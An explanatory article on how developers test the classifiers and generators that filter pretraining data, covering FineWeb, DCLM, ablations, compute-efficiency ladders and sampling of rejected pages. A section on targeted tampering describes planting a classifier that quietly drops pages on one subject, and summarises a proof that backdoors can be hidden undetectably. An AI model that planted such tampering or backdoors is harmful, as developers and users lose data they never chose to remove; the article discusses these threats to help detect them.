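# How developers test the models that filter, label and generate training data

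## What auxiliary data models do and how they can fail

A large language model acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, over trillions of words of text. Most of that text comes from the web, usually through Common Crawl, a public archive that has collected snapshots of websites since 2007. Raw web text contains menus, advertisements, spam, gibberish and many copies of the same pages, so developers select which parts to use, and they use other models to do much of the selecting.

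An auxiliary data model prepares another model's training data by filtering, labelling, judging, rewriting or generating text or images. Developers build some of these models themselves and also use models made by others. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026), for example, scored pages with classifiers from Hugging Face, a public repository of models. One classifier was named after a well-known filter, FineWeb-Edu, but was a faster re-implementation by other people, with a different architecture and comparable accuracy.

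### One page on its way to the corpus

Suppose an amateur sailor has written a web page explaining the tides. The first step is text extraction, which separates the article from the code, navigation links and cookie notice around it. Common Crawl offers a ready-made text version of every page, but Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, found that it kept too much menu text, so they extracted the text from the raw pages with an open-source tool.

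Rule-based filters come next. The FineWeb pipeline checks each page's address against a blocklist of adult sites, and a small language classifier must give the page a score of at least 0.65 for English. Other rules, based only on the form of the text, remove a page if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation, if at least 10% of its characters are in duplicated lines, or if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. The sailor's essay would pass, but a table of high-water times on the same site would probably be removed because its lines are all short and have no full stops.

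Deduplication then removes copies. FineWeb uses MinHash to compute 112 numerical fingerprints from each document's five-word sequences. It divides the fingerprints into 14 groups of eight and treats two documents as duplicates if all eight fingerprints match in any group. For documents whose five-word sequences overlap by a fraction *s*, the chance of a match is 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴, or 77% at an overlap of 0.75 and 98.8% at 0.85. If ten sites have copied the essay almost word for word, one copy should remain.

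A quality classifier then scores the page, and a threshold determines whether to keep or discard it. Some teams use finer divisions than keep or discard. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of openly documented language models, describes a pipeline that sorts pages into 24 topics and divides each topic into 20 bands by quality score, which makes 480 buckets. The training mixture specifies how much text to draw from each bucket, and text from the higher-scoring bands may appear more than once.

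In the same report, the developers started with 252.6 billion web documents. Rules cut these to 38.8 billion and deduplication to 9.7 billion, and the final mixture drew on 3.15 billion, about one in eighty of the original number. Several teams may also filter the same page in succession. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which describes a Turkish language model, applied a further quality filter to the Turkish part of an existing public corpus, and this could not recover anything the earlier pipeline had wrongly removed.

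### Two recipes for a quality classifier

To build the FineWeb-Edu classifier, Penedo and colleagues had Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a large model from Meta, score 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. The large model is called the annotator because it labels the examples on which a smaller classifier trains. Their prompt defined quality as a total of points added one at a time: one for some basic information on an educational topic, a third for introducing key concepts from school curricula, a fifth for being perfectly suited to teaching. They also directed the annotator to look for material at primary and middle school level, to keep it from favouring highly technical pages. By design, a specialist's page on tidal mathematics may therefore score below a less technical one.

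Running a model of that size over all of FineWeb, about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), would have been far too expensive, so the team used a small model to predict the annotator's scores. It consisted of an embedding model, which turns a document into a list of numbers representing its content, and a linear regression on top. The team trained only the regression, using 410,000 of the annotated pages. They rounded each prediction to a whole number and kept pages at 3 or above. Scoring took 6,000 hours of processor time on high-end chips, and the filter kept 1.3 trillion tokens, roughly 9% of the text.

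The small model reached an F1 score of 82% on the remaining 50,000 annotated pages. F1 combines the share of passed pages that deserved to pass with the share of deserving pages that passed. A page counted as deserving if Llama had given it at least 3. The score therefore measures how closely the small model matches Llama, and the small model is marked correct when it repeats a mistake that Llama makes consistently.

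DCLM, a public testbed for comparing training datasets, uses a classifier that learned what to keep from examples, without a written definition. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) trained a fastText classifier, a very fast model that works from words and short word sequences, on about 400,000 documents, half of them positive examples and half negative. The positives came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers generated largely by GPT-4, and from high-scoring posts on a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The negatives were random pages from an already cleaned web corpus. The team then used the classifier to filter documents, keeping the 10% with the highest scores.

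Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, set out what such a classifier computes. If it is as accurate as possible, its score for a document *x* is

*s*(*x*) = *p*₊(*x*) / (*p*₊(*x*) + *p*₋(*x*)),

where *p*₊ is the probability of finding such a document among the positives and *p*₋ the probability of finding it among the negatives. A page three times as likely among the positives scores 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75. Truth, clarity and usefulness enter only so far as they distinguish the two piles of examples, and anything else that distinguishes them enters too, including tone and subject.

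FineWeb-Edu keeps text that scores at least 3, so the amount it keeps depends on how well the pool scores, whereas a rule that keeps the top 10% retains the same share of any pool. Both teams chose their thresholds by training models on the filtered text and comparing the results. *PLLuM* (2025), on a family of Polish language models, describes a more traditional approach, in which a classifier was trained on 2,520 documents that people had marked as high or low quality.

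### Models that write text

The scorers described above attach a number or label to existing text. Other auxiliary data models produce text that goes into the corpus, for instance by rephrasing web pages or composing exercises. The Olmo 3 pipeline uses both kinds. To find documents with sensitive personal data among its academic PDFs, the team prompted two versions of Google's Gemma 3 to label them, then removed 4.9% of the pool based on the labels. The team had earlier converted the PDFs to plain text with olmOCR, a model that transcribes documents.

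A scorer can wrongly keep or wrongly remove a document, but it doesn't change the text. A model that writes text can leave out a paragraph, change a number in a table or add a claim that wasn't in the original, and if the output is fluent, nobody can detect these errors from the output alone. The Olmo team excluded any document in which olmOCR had failed on more than one page in 250. This addresses outright failures, but a cleanly transcribed page with one wrong digit would still get through, and finding the error requires comparing the page with its source.

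### Three kinds of fault

Honest error is a mistake that nobody intended. One example comes from a rule rather than a model. C4, an early web dataset, dropped every page that contained a curly bracket, which is rare in ordinary prose but common in several programming languages. Penedo and colleagues adopted the rule for their own dataset after it produced a small gain on a test of common sense and removed 2.8% of the tokens. Their documentation warns that code is probably scarce because of some of the filtering steps, and advises users to add it from elsewhere. A classifier can learn an equivalent shortcut from its training examples, but it has no explicit rule that someone could find and delete. Errors in the annotator's labels also matter. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that filtering became substantially worse when the researchers flipped some of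 the labels at random.

Subtle bias is a consistent tilt in a model's scores towards a property other than the one the developer wanted. For example, two accounts of the tides might contain the same facts, one written like an encyclopedia and the other in a sailor's chatty voice. A classifier biased towards encyclopedic style passes only the first, and a reviewer who looked at that single decision would find little to object to. The title of *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) describes this concern.

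*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorted web pages by topic and format and examined how filtering with the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers changed the proportions. Both classifiers raised the share of knowledge articles, tutorials and academic writing, though DCLM's kept more creative writing and comment sections. The paper then tested how much of each classifier's benefit could be reproduced by picking pages at random in the proportions of topic and format that the classifier had produced. This recovered 84% of the average benchmark improvement for FineWeb-Edu's classifier and 35% for DCLM's. Much of what the FineWeb-Edu classifier selects for is therefore topic and format.

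Filters can also remove mentions of some groups of people more than others. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) applied seven filters to web text and counted the mentions of named individuals that each removed. A widely used list of offensive words removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. A filter based on similarity to Wikipedia removed 12.7% for women and 15.1% for men. Evidently, the direction of one filter's bias is a poor guide to the direction of another's.

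Targeted tampering is a deliberate change that makes an auxiliary data model misbehave on a narrow subject or pattern and behave normally elsewhere. For example, someone could train a quality classifier to give low scores to any page about one company's safety record, then publish it. The classifier would score other pages sensibly, and a developer who adopted it would lose pages on that subject without knowing it. Classifiers can also score a subject low for legitimate reasons. Pipelines routinely exclude adult sites, and the work on token-level filtering trains classifiers to identify material that a model should not learn. The example is tampering because the developer did not choose the exclusion and does not know about it.

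Inspecting a borrowed classifier may not reveal whether it contains a backdoor, a secret way of altering its output. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can hide a backdoor so well that no efficient test will find it. For any model, the backdoor can be hidden from tests that only submit inputs and observe outputs. For certain training methods, it can be hidden even from tests with full access to the model and its training data. The proof shows that such backdoors are possible, but it is not evidence that any quality classifier in use contains one.

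### Checks and the numbers behind them

Most of these faults would be easy to find if people could read all the documents, but there are too many. The Olmo 3 pool still held 9.7 billion documents after deduplication. Someone who read one a minute, eight hours a day for 250 days a year, would need about 80,000 years to finish. A classifier that misjudged only 1% of these documents would make 97 million mistakes. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that most developers do not release the scripts needed to reproduce their filters, which makes the faults even harder for outsiders to find.

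Developers rely on four checks instead:

- In an ablation, they train otherwise identical models on data prepared in two ways and compare the results.
- They read samples of the documents that a filter keeps and of the rejected documents, the ones it removes.
- They run independent classifiers over the same documents and measure the agreement between them.
- They fix the version of every model and keep score provenance, a record of which model version, prompt, settings and threshold produced each document's score and the decision on it.

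One statistic that recurs in these tests is AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen good document higher than a randomly chosen bad one. If three good documents score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two bad ones score 0.5 and 0.2, there are six pairs of one good and one bad document. The good document scores higher in every pair except 0.4 and 0.5, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier would give 1.

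Rank correlation measures how closely two classifiers agree on the order of documents, even if their scores run on different scales. Suppose one classifier ranks five pages 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another ranks the same pages 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. Spearman's coefficient is 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a page's two ranks and *n* is the number of pages. Four pages have moved by one place, so the sum is 4 and the coefficient is 0.8. Kendall's coefficient compares pairs of pages. Eight of the ten pairs are in the same order and two are reversed, so the coefficient is (8 − 2)/10, or 0.6. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) computed both coefficients, then examined the 20 documents that rose furthest and the 20 that fell furthest between classifiers. Both coefficients cover the whole ranking, but a filter acts only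 at its threshold. Two classifiers that each keep ten pages out of a hundred may correlate well overall and still have only four of those ten in common.

Seed noise is the variation between training runs that differ only in their random starting values and the order of the data. Suppose two models trained on one dataset score 42.5 and 43.1 on a benchmark, and two trained on a rival dataset score 42.7 and 43.3. The rival is ahead by 0.2 on average, but repeating a run on the same data moved the score by 0.6, so these results don't show which dataset is better. Penedo and colleagues trained two models for every version of their data, with different seeds and different random samples of the text, and compared the averages. Two runs give only a rough idea of the noise, and Li and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they could not sufficiently explore how much their results vary between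 seeds.

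## The case for judging a filter by the models trained on its output

Developers filter text to get a better model, so the most direct test of a filter is to train models on the text it keeps. On this view, developers should keep or drop a filter based on whether it leads to better models, however odd or sensible its choices look.

People know little about what a model gains from a particular page, which is the main reason to judge a filter by the models trained on its output. Spam is easy to recognise, but many of the decisions are between pages that all look passable, and the value of each depends on the rest of the corpus. A tenth clear explanation of the tides may add less than one clumsy page on reading a tide table. A strict filter also leaves less text, so the model may see each page more often. Testing the trained model measures the combined result of these effects, which a reviewer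 can't judge by reading one page at a time. It also provides evidence from outside the filter. The F1 score of the FineWeb-Edu classifier measured how well it reproduced its annotator's judgments, but a benchmark's answer key doesn't depend on the annotator's opinion.

Penedo and colleagues found, by training models on different versions of FineWeb, that removing more duplicates does not always produce better models. They had reasonably expected that it would, so they first removed duplicates across all 96 of their Common Crawl snapshots together. This removed as much as 90% of the text in the oldest snapshots, yet a model trained on the result was barely better than one trained on text with the duplicates left in. They then took a single snapshot from 2013 and trained one model on the 31 billion tokens that had survived and another on 171 billion tokens from the text they had removed. The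 second model was better. When the team looked at the documents, they found more advertisements, incoherent lists of keywords and bad formatting in the surviving text. Deduplicating each snapshot separately left 20 trillion tokens instead of 4 trillion, and the scores rose to match those of RefinedWeb, a strong public dataset.

### An ablation step by step

To test whether classifier B should replace classifier A, a developer must have both score the same pool of documents, after the same text extraction, rules and deduplication. If B scored a newer crawl, any improvement might come from the newer pages. The two should also keep the same amount of text. If A keeps 10% of the pool and B keeps 20%, the experiment compares two levels of strictness as well as two classifiers.

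Next, the developer gives the models the same architecture, number of parameters, learning rate and other settings, and number of training tokens, so that only their data differs. If the number of tokens weren't fixed, a model whose filter kept more text might train for longer, and longer training usually improves a model whatever the filter.

The developer then trains several models on each dataset, as Penedo and colleagues did, to avoid mistaking variation between random seeds for a difference between the filters.

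To compare the models, the developer measures their loss and benchmark scores. Loss is a model's error in predicting text it did not see in training. A common unit is bits per byte, the average number of bits the model would need to encode each byte of the text, and lower is better. Loss responds to small improvements even in small models, which may do no better than guessing on a hard benchmark. Benchmarks are closer to what people want from a model, but their scores need adjusting before averaging, because guessing scores 25% on questions with four options and 50% on questions with two. Li and colleagues rescale each task so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1. An accuracy of 40% on four-option questions becomes (40 − 25)/(100 − 25), or 0.20.

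Finally, the developer repeats the comparison with larger models, since a filter that suits a small model may not suit a large one. Larger runs take far more computing time. In the DCLM testbed, a run at the smallest size takes about 26 hours on a single H100, a high-end training chip, and a run at the largest size takes about 7,300. Developers therefore make most of their decisions on small runs.

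### How DCLM and FineWeb made this common practice

Researchers often used to compare datasets using models that also differed in architecture, compute or settings, so it was hard to tell whether the data caused the difference in results. In 2024, Li and colleagues addressed this with DCLM, which fixed the training recipe at each of five scales and let participants change only the data. The smallest scale trained a model of 412 million parameters on 8.2 billion tokens, and the largest trained one of 6.9 billion parameters on 276 billion tokens. The team ran 416 baseline experiments and scored the models on up to 53 tasks. For its main comparisons, it used a subset of 22 tasks, called CORE, which gives fairly steady results even for small models.

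One set of experiments used models of 1.4 billion parameters to compare ways of choosing documents. All the methods started from web text that had already passed rule-based filters.

| Method of selection | CORE score (%) |
|---|---|
| Rules only, no further selection | 27.5 |
| Pages that other pages are likely to link to (PageRank, top 20%) | 26.1 |
| Removal of documents with similar meaning | 27.1 |
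| Linear classifier on document embeddings | 27.2 |
| Asking a language model whether the document is helpful | 28.6 |
| Text that a small language model finds easy to predict | 29.0 |
| Text on which a small language model is most confident | 29.2 |
| fastText classifier | 30.2 |

Filtering by PageRank did worse than no further selection, and the language model that reads each document did worse than fastText, a much simpler classifier. Someone choosing from descriptions alone might well have picked the language model or PageRank, which helped to make Google's search engine successful. Li and colleagues had little evidence on how much scores vary with the random seed, so gaps of a few tenths in this table may be due to chance, but the four-point gap between PageRank and fastText is harder to dismiss.

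Another surprise was that the filter worked better when its classifier learned from generated instructions and answers combined with Reddit explanations than when it learned from Wikipedia. In tests with models of 6.9 billion parameters, the fastText method, the negative examples and the 10% threshold stayed the same, and only the positive examples changed. Wikipedia gave a CORE score of 35.7, and a mixture of Wikipedia, books and web pages linked from Reddit gave 37.5. The instructions and Reddit explanations, which DCLM adopted, gave 41.0. Keeping 15% of documents instead of 10% lowered that score to 39.8, and keeping 20% lowered it to 38.7.

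Li and colleagues report that changing details of the filtering model raised accuracy on MMLU, a test of four-option exam-style questions, from 35% to 44% for models of about 7 billion parameters trained on 280 billion tokens. Guessing scores 25%, so the margin over chance nearly doubled, from 10 points to 19, with no change to the model being trained or the length of training. They also found that human judgements of quality had limited value for choosing data, which encouraged other developers to trust training runs over their own reading of the data.

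Also in 2024, Penedo and colleagues applied the same method to almost every step in building FineWeb. They trained more than 70 models of 1.71 billion parameters, which took about 80,000 chip-hours. Most tests of filters used 28 billion tokens per model, and the runs that confirmed the combined effect of several steps used 350 billion. The team chose benchmarks whose scores in small runs varied little between random samples of the same dataset, rose steadily during training, and exceeded chance at that model size.

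FineWeb's rules on punctuation, duplicated lines and short lines came from this process. The team looked for statistics that differed between a better and a worse version of the 2013 snapshot and drew up 16 candidate rules. It then trained models on the output of each rule and kept the three that helped most. Together, these three removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average benchmark score by about 1%. In short training runs, a stricter punctuation rule from an earlier dataset gave a larger gain than any other single rule from that dataset. The team rejected it because it removed around 30% of the tokens, and a full training run needs enough text.

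The gains from the FineWeb-Edu classifier were larger. After 350 billion tokens, a model trained on the filtered text scored 37% on MMLU and 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. A model trained on unfiltered FineWeb scored 33% and 46%. The model trained on filtered text had reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while one trained on Matrix, the next best public dataset on that test, needed about 300 billion to reach a similar score. For models of the same size, that is nearly eight times as much computation.

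Ablations soon became routine in projects with smaller budgets. *GAPERON* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of French and English models built with public funding. To choose English web data, the team trained four models of 1.5 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens each: one on an unfiltered corpus, two on a looser and a stricter selection made by the team's own quality classifier, and one on FineWeb-Edu. The models trained on the stricter selection and on FineWeb-Edu performed best, so the team used both datasets.

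### Reflection's scaling ladder

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), from Reflection, an AI company that releases its models for others to download, gives a detailed account of current practice. Beam has 501.3 billion parameters but uses only 23.4 billion for each token, because it sends the token through a few specialised parts of the network. These active parameters largely determine the cost of training.

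Reflection tests every proposed change to its pretraining recipe, including changes to the data, on a series of models ranging from about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters. It credits the method to Microsoft AI's report on MAI-Thinking-1. All the models in the series have the same number of training tokens per active parameter and the same ratio of network width to depth. Reflection found little signal in models with fewer than 0.5 billion active parameters, so results from the smallest models carry little weight in its decisions.

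A ladder makes it possible to convert a change in loss into a saving in compute. Loss falls as compute rises, but by less and less, so an improvement of 0.006 is hard to interpret by itself: it might be worth a few per cent more training or half as much again. Reflection first trains the baseline recipe on every rung and fits a curve to the results:

*L*(*C*) = *aC*ᵇ + *c*.

Here *C* is the training compute, *L* is the loss on a validation set (text held back for measurement), and *c* is the loss that, according to the curve, would remain however much compute the developer added. The other term, *aC*ᵇ, is the reducible loss, which shrinks as compute grows because the exponent *b* is negative.

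If a changed recipe reaches loss *L* with compute *C*, its compute efficiency is the compute that the baseline would need to reach *L*, divided by *C*. Solving the curve for compute gives

CE = (1/*C*) × ((*L* − *c*)/*a*)^(1/*b*).

Suppose, for example, that the baseline has a loss of 0.600 bits per byte, of which 0.200 is irreducible and 0.400 is reducible. With the same compute, a new filter lowers the total loss to 0.594 and the reducible loss to 0.394. The ratio of the reducible losses is 0.394/0.400, or 0.985. If *b* is −0.05, then 1/*b* is −20, and the compute efficiency is 0.985⁻²⁰, or about 1.35. The baseline would therefore need about 35% more compute to match the new filter, although the total loss fell by only 1%.

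The result depends heavily on the fitted curve. With an exponent of −0.10, the same fall in loss would give a compute efficiency of only 1.16. The conversion also magnifies noise. In the first example, a random difference of 0.001 in the loss would look like a 5% change in compute efficiency. Reflection found that compute efficiency had to change by more than 5% in either direction to stand out from the noise of training seeds and sampling. Before adopting a change, Reflection also requires that the improvement be reliable across the rungs and that the change not harm training stability or benchmark results.

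Small runs can also hide the downside of a strict filter. Beam's pretraining drew 8.44 trillion tokens of code from a stock of 3.65 trillion, so the model trained on each token 2.3 times on average. A run a hundredth of the length needs only 84 billion tokens of code. If it drew them from the full stock, it would repeat almost nothing, and a filter that had removed half the stock would seem to have no downside. Reflection therefore shrinks the stock in proportion to the run, here to about 36 billion tokens, so that the small model repeats its data as often as the large one will. Each larger sample includes all the documents in the smaller ones, which makes differences between run sizes easier to interpret.

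Reflection periodically trains the next-largest model on the ladder with many accepted changes combined. If the result matches the projection, the combined recipe becomes the new baseline. The combined run can expose changes that help individually but interfere with one another, which separate ablations would miss.

### Comparing classifiers on the ladder

Reflection used the ladder to compare its own quality classifier for English web pages with DCLM's. Each classifier sorted the same corpus into quality tiers, and a fixed schedule set how often a training run repeated the text in each tier, with better tiers repeated more. The schedule and token budget were also the same for both classifiers, so the runs differed only in how the classifiers had assigned documents to tiers.

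On validation text from the general web, Reflection's classifier achieved an average compute efficiency of 1.35 relative to DCLM's over the ladder, a gain well above the 5% threshold. Reflection had also compared the classifiers' judgement using tests that needed less compute, including one on a small set of hand-picked documents, and these tests ranked the classifiers in the same order. It still treated the training runs as the primary evidence, reasoning that agreement with human judgement does not necessarily predict compute efficiency.

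In one of the experiment's two controls, the team sampled evenly from the tiers its own classifier had ranked highest, to separate the benefit of choosing those documents from the benefit of repeating the best of them more often. In later tests with the classifier held fixed, the final schedule was about 10% more compute-efficient than even sampling, so the schedule itself helped modestly.

The other control used validation sets of code and of STEM text (science, technology, engineering and mathematics). Only the English web data differed between runs, so Reflection expected the loss on these sets to stay roughly the same. A large change would suggest that something else had changed by accident, such as the share of code in the mixture. It could also mean that one classifier had affected technical material within the web pages, and the team would have to find out which explanation was right.

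The comparison is strong evidence that the new classifier suits Reflection's purpose, but it has two limits. The company tested its own product on its own validation sets, and an outsider can't easily tell how closely those sets resemble the pages its classifier prefers. The gain is also in predicting general web text, and English web pages made up only 35% of Beam's training tokens, so it does not mean that Beam as a whole needed 35% less compute or would answer 35% more questions correctly.

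Training runs can also help a developer find faulty documents. In midtraining, a later stage that concentrates on reasoning and coding, Reflection tests each new source in a small run that draws half its data from the existing mixture and half from the new one. The team makes training deterministic, so the same data in the same order always gives the same result. When the loss suddenly jumps, staff can trace the jump to a particular batch and inspect it. These inspections led them to write filters for corrupted text, broken formatting and excessive repetition, faults they could not have identified from a single score at the end of the run.

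### What the runs leave unmeasured

People who judge filters by training runs accept that a run measures only what its validation sets and benchmarks contain. A filter can therefore do well by keeping text that resembles the test, or even copies of it. Reflection guards against copies by removing any training document that contains at least 30% of the distinct 13-token sequences in a test sample. A 112-token sample has up to 100 such sequences, so 30 matches are enough to exclude a document, even if the copied passage is a small part of a long page.

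The danger is greater when the filter gives high scores to text that looks like a test. Godey and colleagues hid 35 benchmark questions, with their answers, among 99,965 ordinary web documents and scored them all with several quality classifiers. DCLM's classifier placed every question from MMLU and from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in the top 5%. If a developer kept only that 5%, any such questions that had leaked onto the web would become about 20 times as common in the training text. At DCLM's own threshold, which keeps the top 10%, they would become ten times as common.

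Li and colleagues tested whether leaked questions explained their results. They removed passages that contained the last sentence of an MMLU question together with one of its answer options, then retrained the model. The retrained model scored 52.7%, up from 51.8%, so copied questions do not seem to account for DCLM's gains. The experiment gives less evidence about whether the classifier favours text in the general style of exam questions, since removing the copies would not remove that text.

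Benchmark scores can also conflict with other measures of a model's usefulness. Godey and colleagues designed their classifier to select accurate, clear and well-written text, with no special preference for educational material. When a large language model rated passages written by the finished models, the versions trained mainly on the selected text tended to beat comparable models in both French and English. On standard benchmarks, they did noticeably worse than most models of similar size. The team acknowledges that other choices, such as how it packed documents together for training, may have contributed, but doubts they mattered much. Supporters of training runs can accept this result, because both measures test models trained on the filter's output. But the two measures would favour different filters, and training more models cannot show which measure matters more.

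Honest errors escape detection when they damage something that nobody tests. FineWeb's rule against curly brackets passed its ablation, but none of the project's eight benchmarks tested whether a model could write a program. A subtle bias may even raise the score if the benchmark shares it, and a targeted fault that affects only a few documents may barely change the average. The developers acknowledge many of these gaps. Penedo and colleagues note that they used only academic benchmarks and tested models that had not been further trained as assistants. Li and colleagues list fairness, safety and languages other than English among the areas their 53 tasks do not cover. They attribute their models' weakness in code and mathematics to the project's focus on language understanding.

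## The case for reading what a filter keeps and what it throws away

FineWeb's benchmarks could not show that its rule against curly brackets was removing code, but someone who read a few hundred of the removed pages would probably have noticed. The strongest reason to inspect documents as well as train models on them is that a reader does not need to know in advance what kind of fault to look for. Reading can also show what went wrong when a training run gives only a lower score.

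The reader can be a person or a judge model, which is a large language model that grades documents against written instructions. A judge model can grade thousands of documents in the time a person takes to read a few, but it grades only what its instructions cover. People are better at noticing things that nobody thought to include in the instructions.

### Good pages in the rejected pile

Many pipelines begin with rules first written for MassiveWeb, the web part of the training data for DeepMind's Gopher model. The rules discard a page if, for example, it is very short or very long, too few of its words contain letters, or it lacks common words such as "the" and "of". Reflection found that these rules, at their usual settings, removed a lot of good technical writing, so it sorted web pages into mathematics, code, STEM, other English and non-English before filtering, and built separate filters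 for each group.

Reflection ran the MassiveWeb rules over the technical web pages it had chosen for Beam to measure what the usual approach would have lost. The rules would have deleted 80–88% of the tokens in each of the three technical groups. That is about 1.8 trillion tokens in total, or 13% of all the distinct text in Beam's pretraining mixture. Pages of equations or code have many symbols and few ordinary sentences, which probably explains most of the loss. The percentages depend on Reflection's judgement that these pages were worth keeping, and they don't measure how much a model gains from them. But a developer who wants a model to write code would want to know about a loss this large before training.

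C4's developers removed text containing any word on a public list of offensive terms. The dataset is available in filtered and unfiltered versions, so outsiders can study the effect of the filtering. Stranisci and Hardmeier report that an earlier audit, by Dodge and colleagues in 2021, found that C4's filtering was associated with fewer terms for groups vulnerable to discrimination. A word list can't distinguish insults from medical writing or from words that people use for themselves. When Stranisci and Hardmeier tried the same list on newer web text, it removed a larger share of mentions of women than of men, and not only among Western people. Among people they classed as post-colonial by origin, it removed 3.0% of mentions of women and 1.6% of mentions of men.

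### Choosing what to read

Nobody can read the whole rejected pile, so the choice of sample determines which faults a reader can find. A random sample of rejected documents shows how often the filter discards something useful, and a random sample of kept documents shows how much poor text gets through. Documents just above and below the threshold show whether it is set sensibly. Samples from particular subjects can reveal losses that are too small to notice in the whole pool.

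Researchers who use language models to screen scientific papers face the same problem. *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems* (2026), a review of climate research, used a model that rejected 2,497 papers with medium or high confidence. The team ran the same model on these papers again with the same instructions. This second pass flagged 154 for another look, and 25 of those ended up in the review. The team then checked a random sample of the 2,343 papers rejected twice, made up of 90 high-confidence and 60 medium-confidence rejections. It sampled the medium-confidence group at a higher rate because the model was less certain about those papers. None of the 90 high-confidence rejections was relevant.

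Readers should label documents without seeing the filter's decision, because it is easier to find fault with a page when they know it was rejected. Several people should label each document independently, since one person's labels may reflect personal taste. In *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes*, AlOtaibi, Alyahya and colleagues (2025) had annotators independently mark 100 Arabic web documents as high or low quality and treated the majority label as correct. They then tested three fastText classifiers against these labels.

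Half the documents came from Common Crawl's ready-made text. On these 50, two of the classifiers agreed with the majority 94% and 92% of the time, but both had an F1 score of 0 because neither identified any good documents. The first classifier made only three mistakes, so at most three of the 50 documents were good, and a classifier that rejected everything would have agreed with the majority at least 94% of the time. The other 50 documents came from a more careful extraction tool. On these, the same two classifiers had F1 scores of 16% and 55%, while the third scored 92%.

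A random sample may contain too few good documents to show whether a filter recognises them. Developers can make up for this with a list of good pages that the filter must keep, drawn from the subjects and formats they care about, such as a tide table, a proof or a bug report. They run every new version of the filter on the list and investigate any page it rejects. The list should stay private, since someone who knew its contents could tamper with the filter while making sure that every page on the list still passed.

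The same idea works in reverse for documents that should not be in the corpus. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026) describes an audit of the kept documents in the Slovak part of FineWeb2, a multilingual successor to FineWeb. An agent, a language model that can use software tools, searched for groups of faulty documents and wrote a rule to find each group. Each rule serves as a test, which fails if any such documents remain, and as a filter, which removes them. After applying the filters, the researchers reran all the tests and found no matches for the groups they had removed. Two tests still failed because they checked for faults in the documents' metadata, and deleting documents would only have hidden those faults.

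### Reading before adopting a rule

Reflection builds inspection into the design of its filters. For each group of web pages, a judge model scored a random sample of several thousand documents from 0 to 4, using instructions written for that group. The team then used the scores to calculate how much each possible rule would improve the text relative to how much it would remove:

*e* = (*q*₁ − *q*₀)/*r*.

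Here *q*₀ is the average score before the rule, *q*₁ is the average score of what remains, and *r* is the fraction of tokens removed. Suppose the average score is 2.0 before a rule removes 10% of the tokens, with an average score of 0.5. The remaining text averages 2.17, so the rule's efficiency is 0.17/0.10, or about 1.7. Another rule removes 30% of the tokens, with an average score of 1.4. It raises the average further, to 2.26, but its efficiency is only about 0.9. Removing documents at random has an expected efficiency of zero.

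The search covers simple rules with one or two conditions, such as a minimum document length. The team inspects the documents that each of the most efficient candidates would remove and keep. It then chooses a rule, sometimes one that ranked lower, and sometimes adjusts the threshold first. It applies the rule to the sample and repeats the search on the remaining documents until no candidate improves the text enough to justify what it would remove.

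Reading what a filter keeps and removes matters because efficiency is an average. A rule that removes a thousand pages of spam and the only 20 pages on a rare subject would score almost as well as one that removes only the spam. Reading the pages also gives the team a chance to catch the judge model's mistakes, which affect every efficiency figure.

### Why easy text is not always good text

Some teams score rejected text with language models instead of reading it themselves. In *Fine PT-PT Web*, Vinagre, Guerra and colleagues (2026) built a corpus of 41 billion tokens of European Portuguese from Portugal's national web archive. To check their rule-based filters, they collected 10,000 documents removed at each stage and 10,000 random documents that passed all the rules. They then had four language models predict each document token by token, assuming that bad text departs from the normal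 patterns of language and is therefore harder to predict.

The two stages that check punctuation, length and other formal features removed documents that were harder to predict than the ones that passed. But the documents removed for repetition were the easiest of all to predict, because once a page has repeated a line several times, a model can easily predict the next copy. Even a model trained mainly on English ranked the groups in the same order. A developer who used predictability as the only measure of quality would conclude that the repetition filter was throwing away the best pages in the corpus.

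The samples of removed documents were also the ones that had broken each rule by the widest margin, so the results reveal little about borderline documents, where wrongful rejections are most likely. One of the paper's examples is a short notice about a colloquium on safety culture that a regional education department helped to organise. The filter removed it for repetition, apparently because the event's title appears in both the headline and the first sentence. The paper presents its examples as text that would undermine the corpus, but many readers would see this one as ordinary local news.

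Vinagre and colleagues saved many such pages by removing repeated lines and lines with fewer than ten letters before applying the rules, so that a menu or duplicated headline no longer got the whole article rejected. In one collection of news and government pages, this raised the number of documents that passed by 19%, from 9.19 million to 10.94 million. They also tried removing leftover HTML tags, but dropped the idea because many belonged to legitimate technical pages, such as HTML tutorials.

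### How many documents are enough

If a group makes up a share *p* of the pool, the chance that a random sample of *n* documents contains at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For a 95% chance, *n* must be about 3/*p*. The table gives the sample sizes for several shares and how long one person would take to read each sample at a document a minute, eight hours a day.

| Share of the pool | Documents for a 95% chance of seeing one | Reading time |
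|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 6 working days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 12 working weeks |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 2.5 working years |

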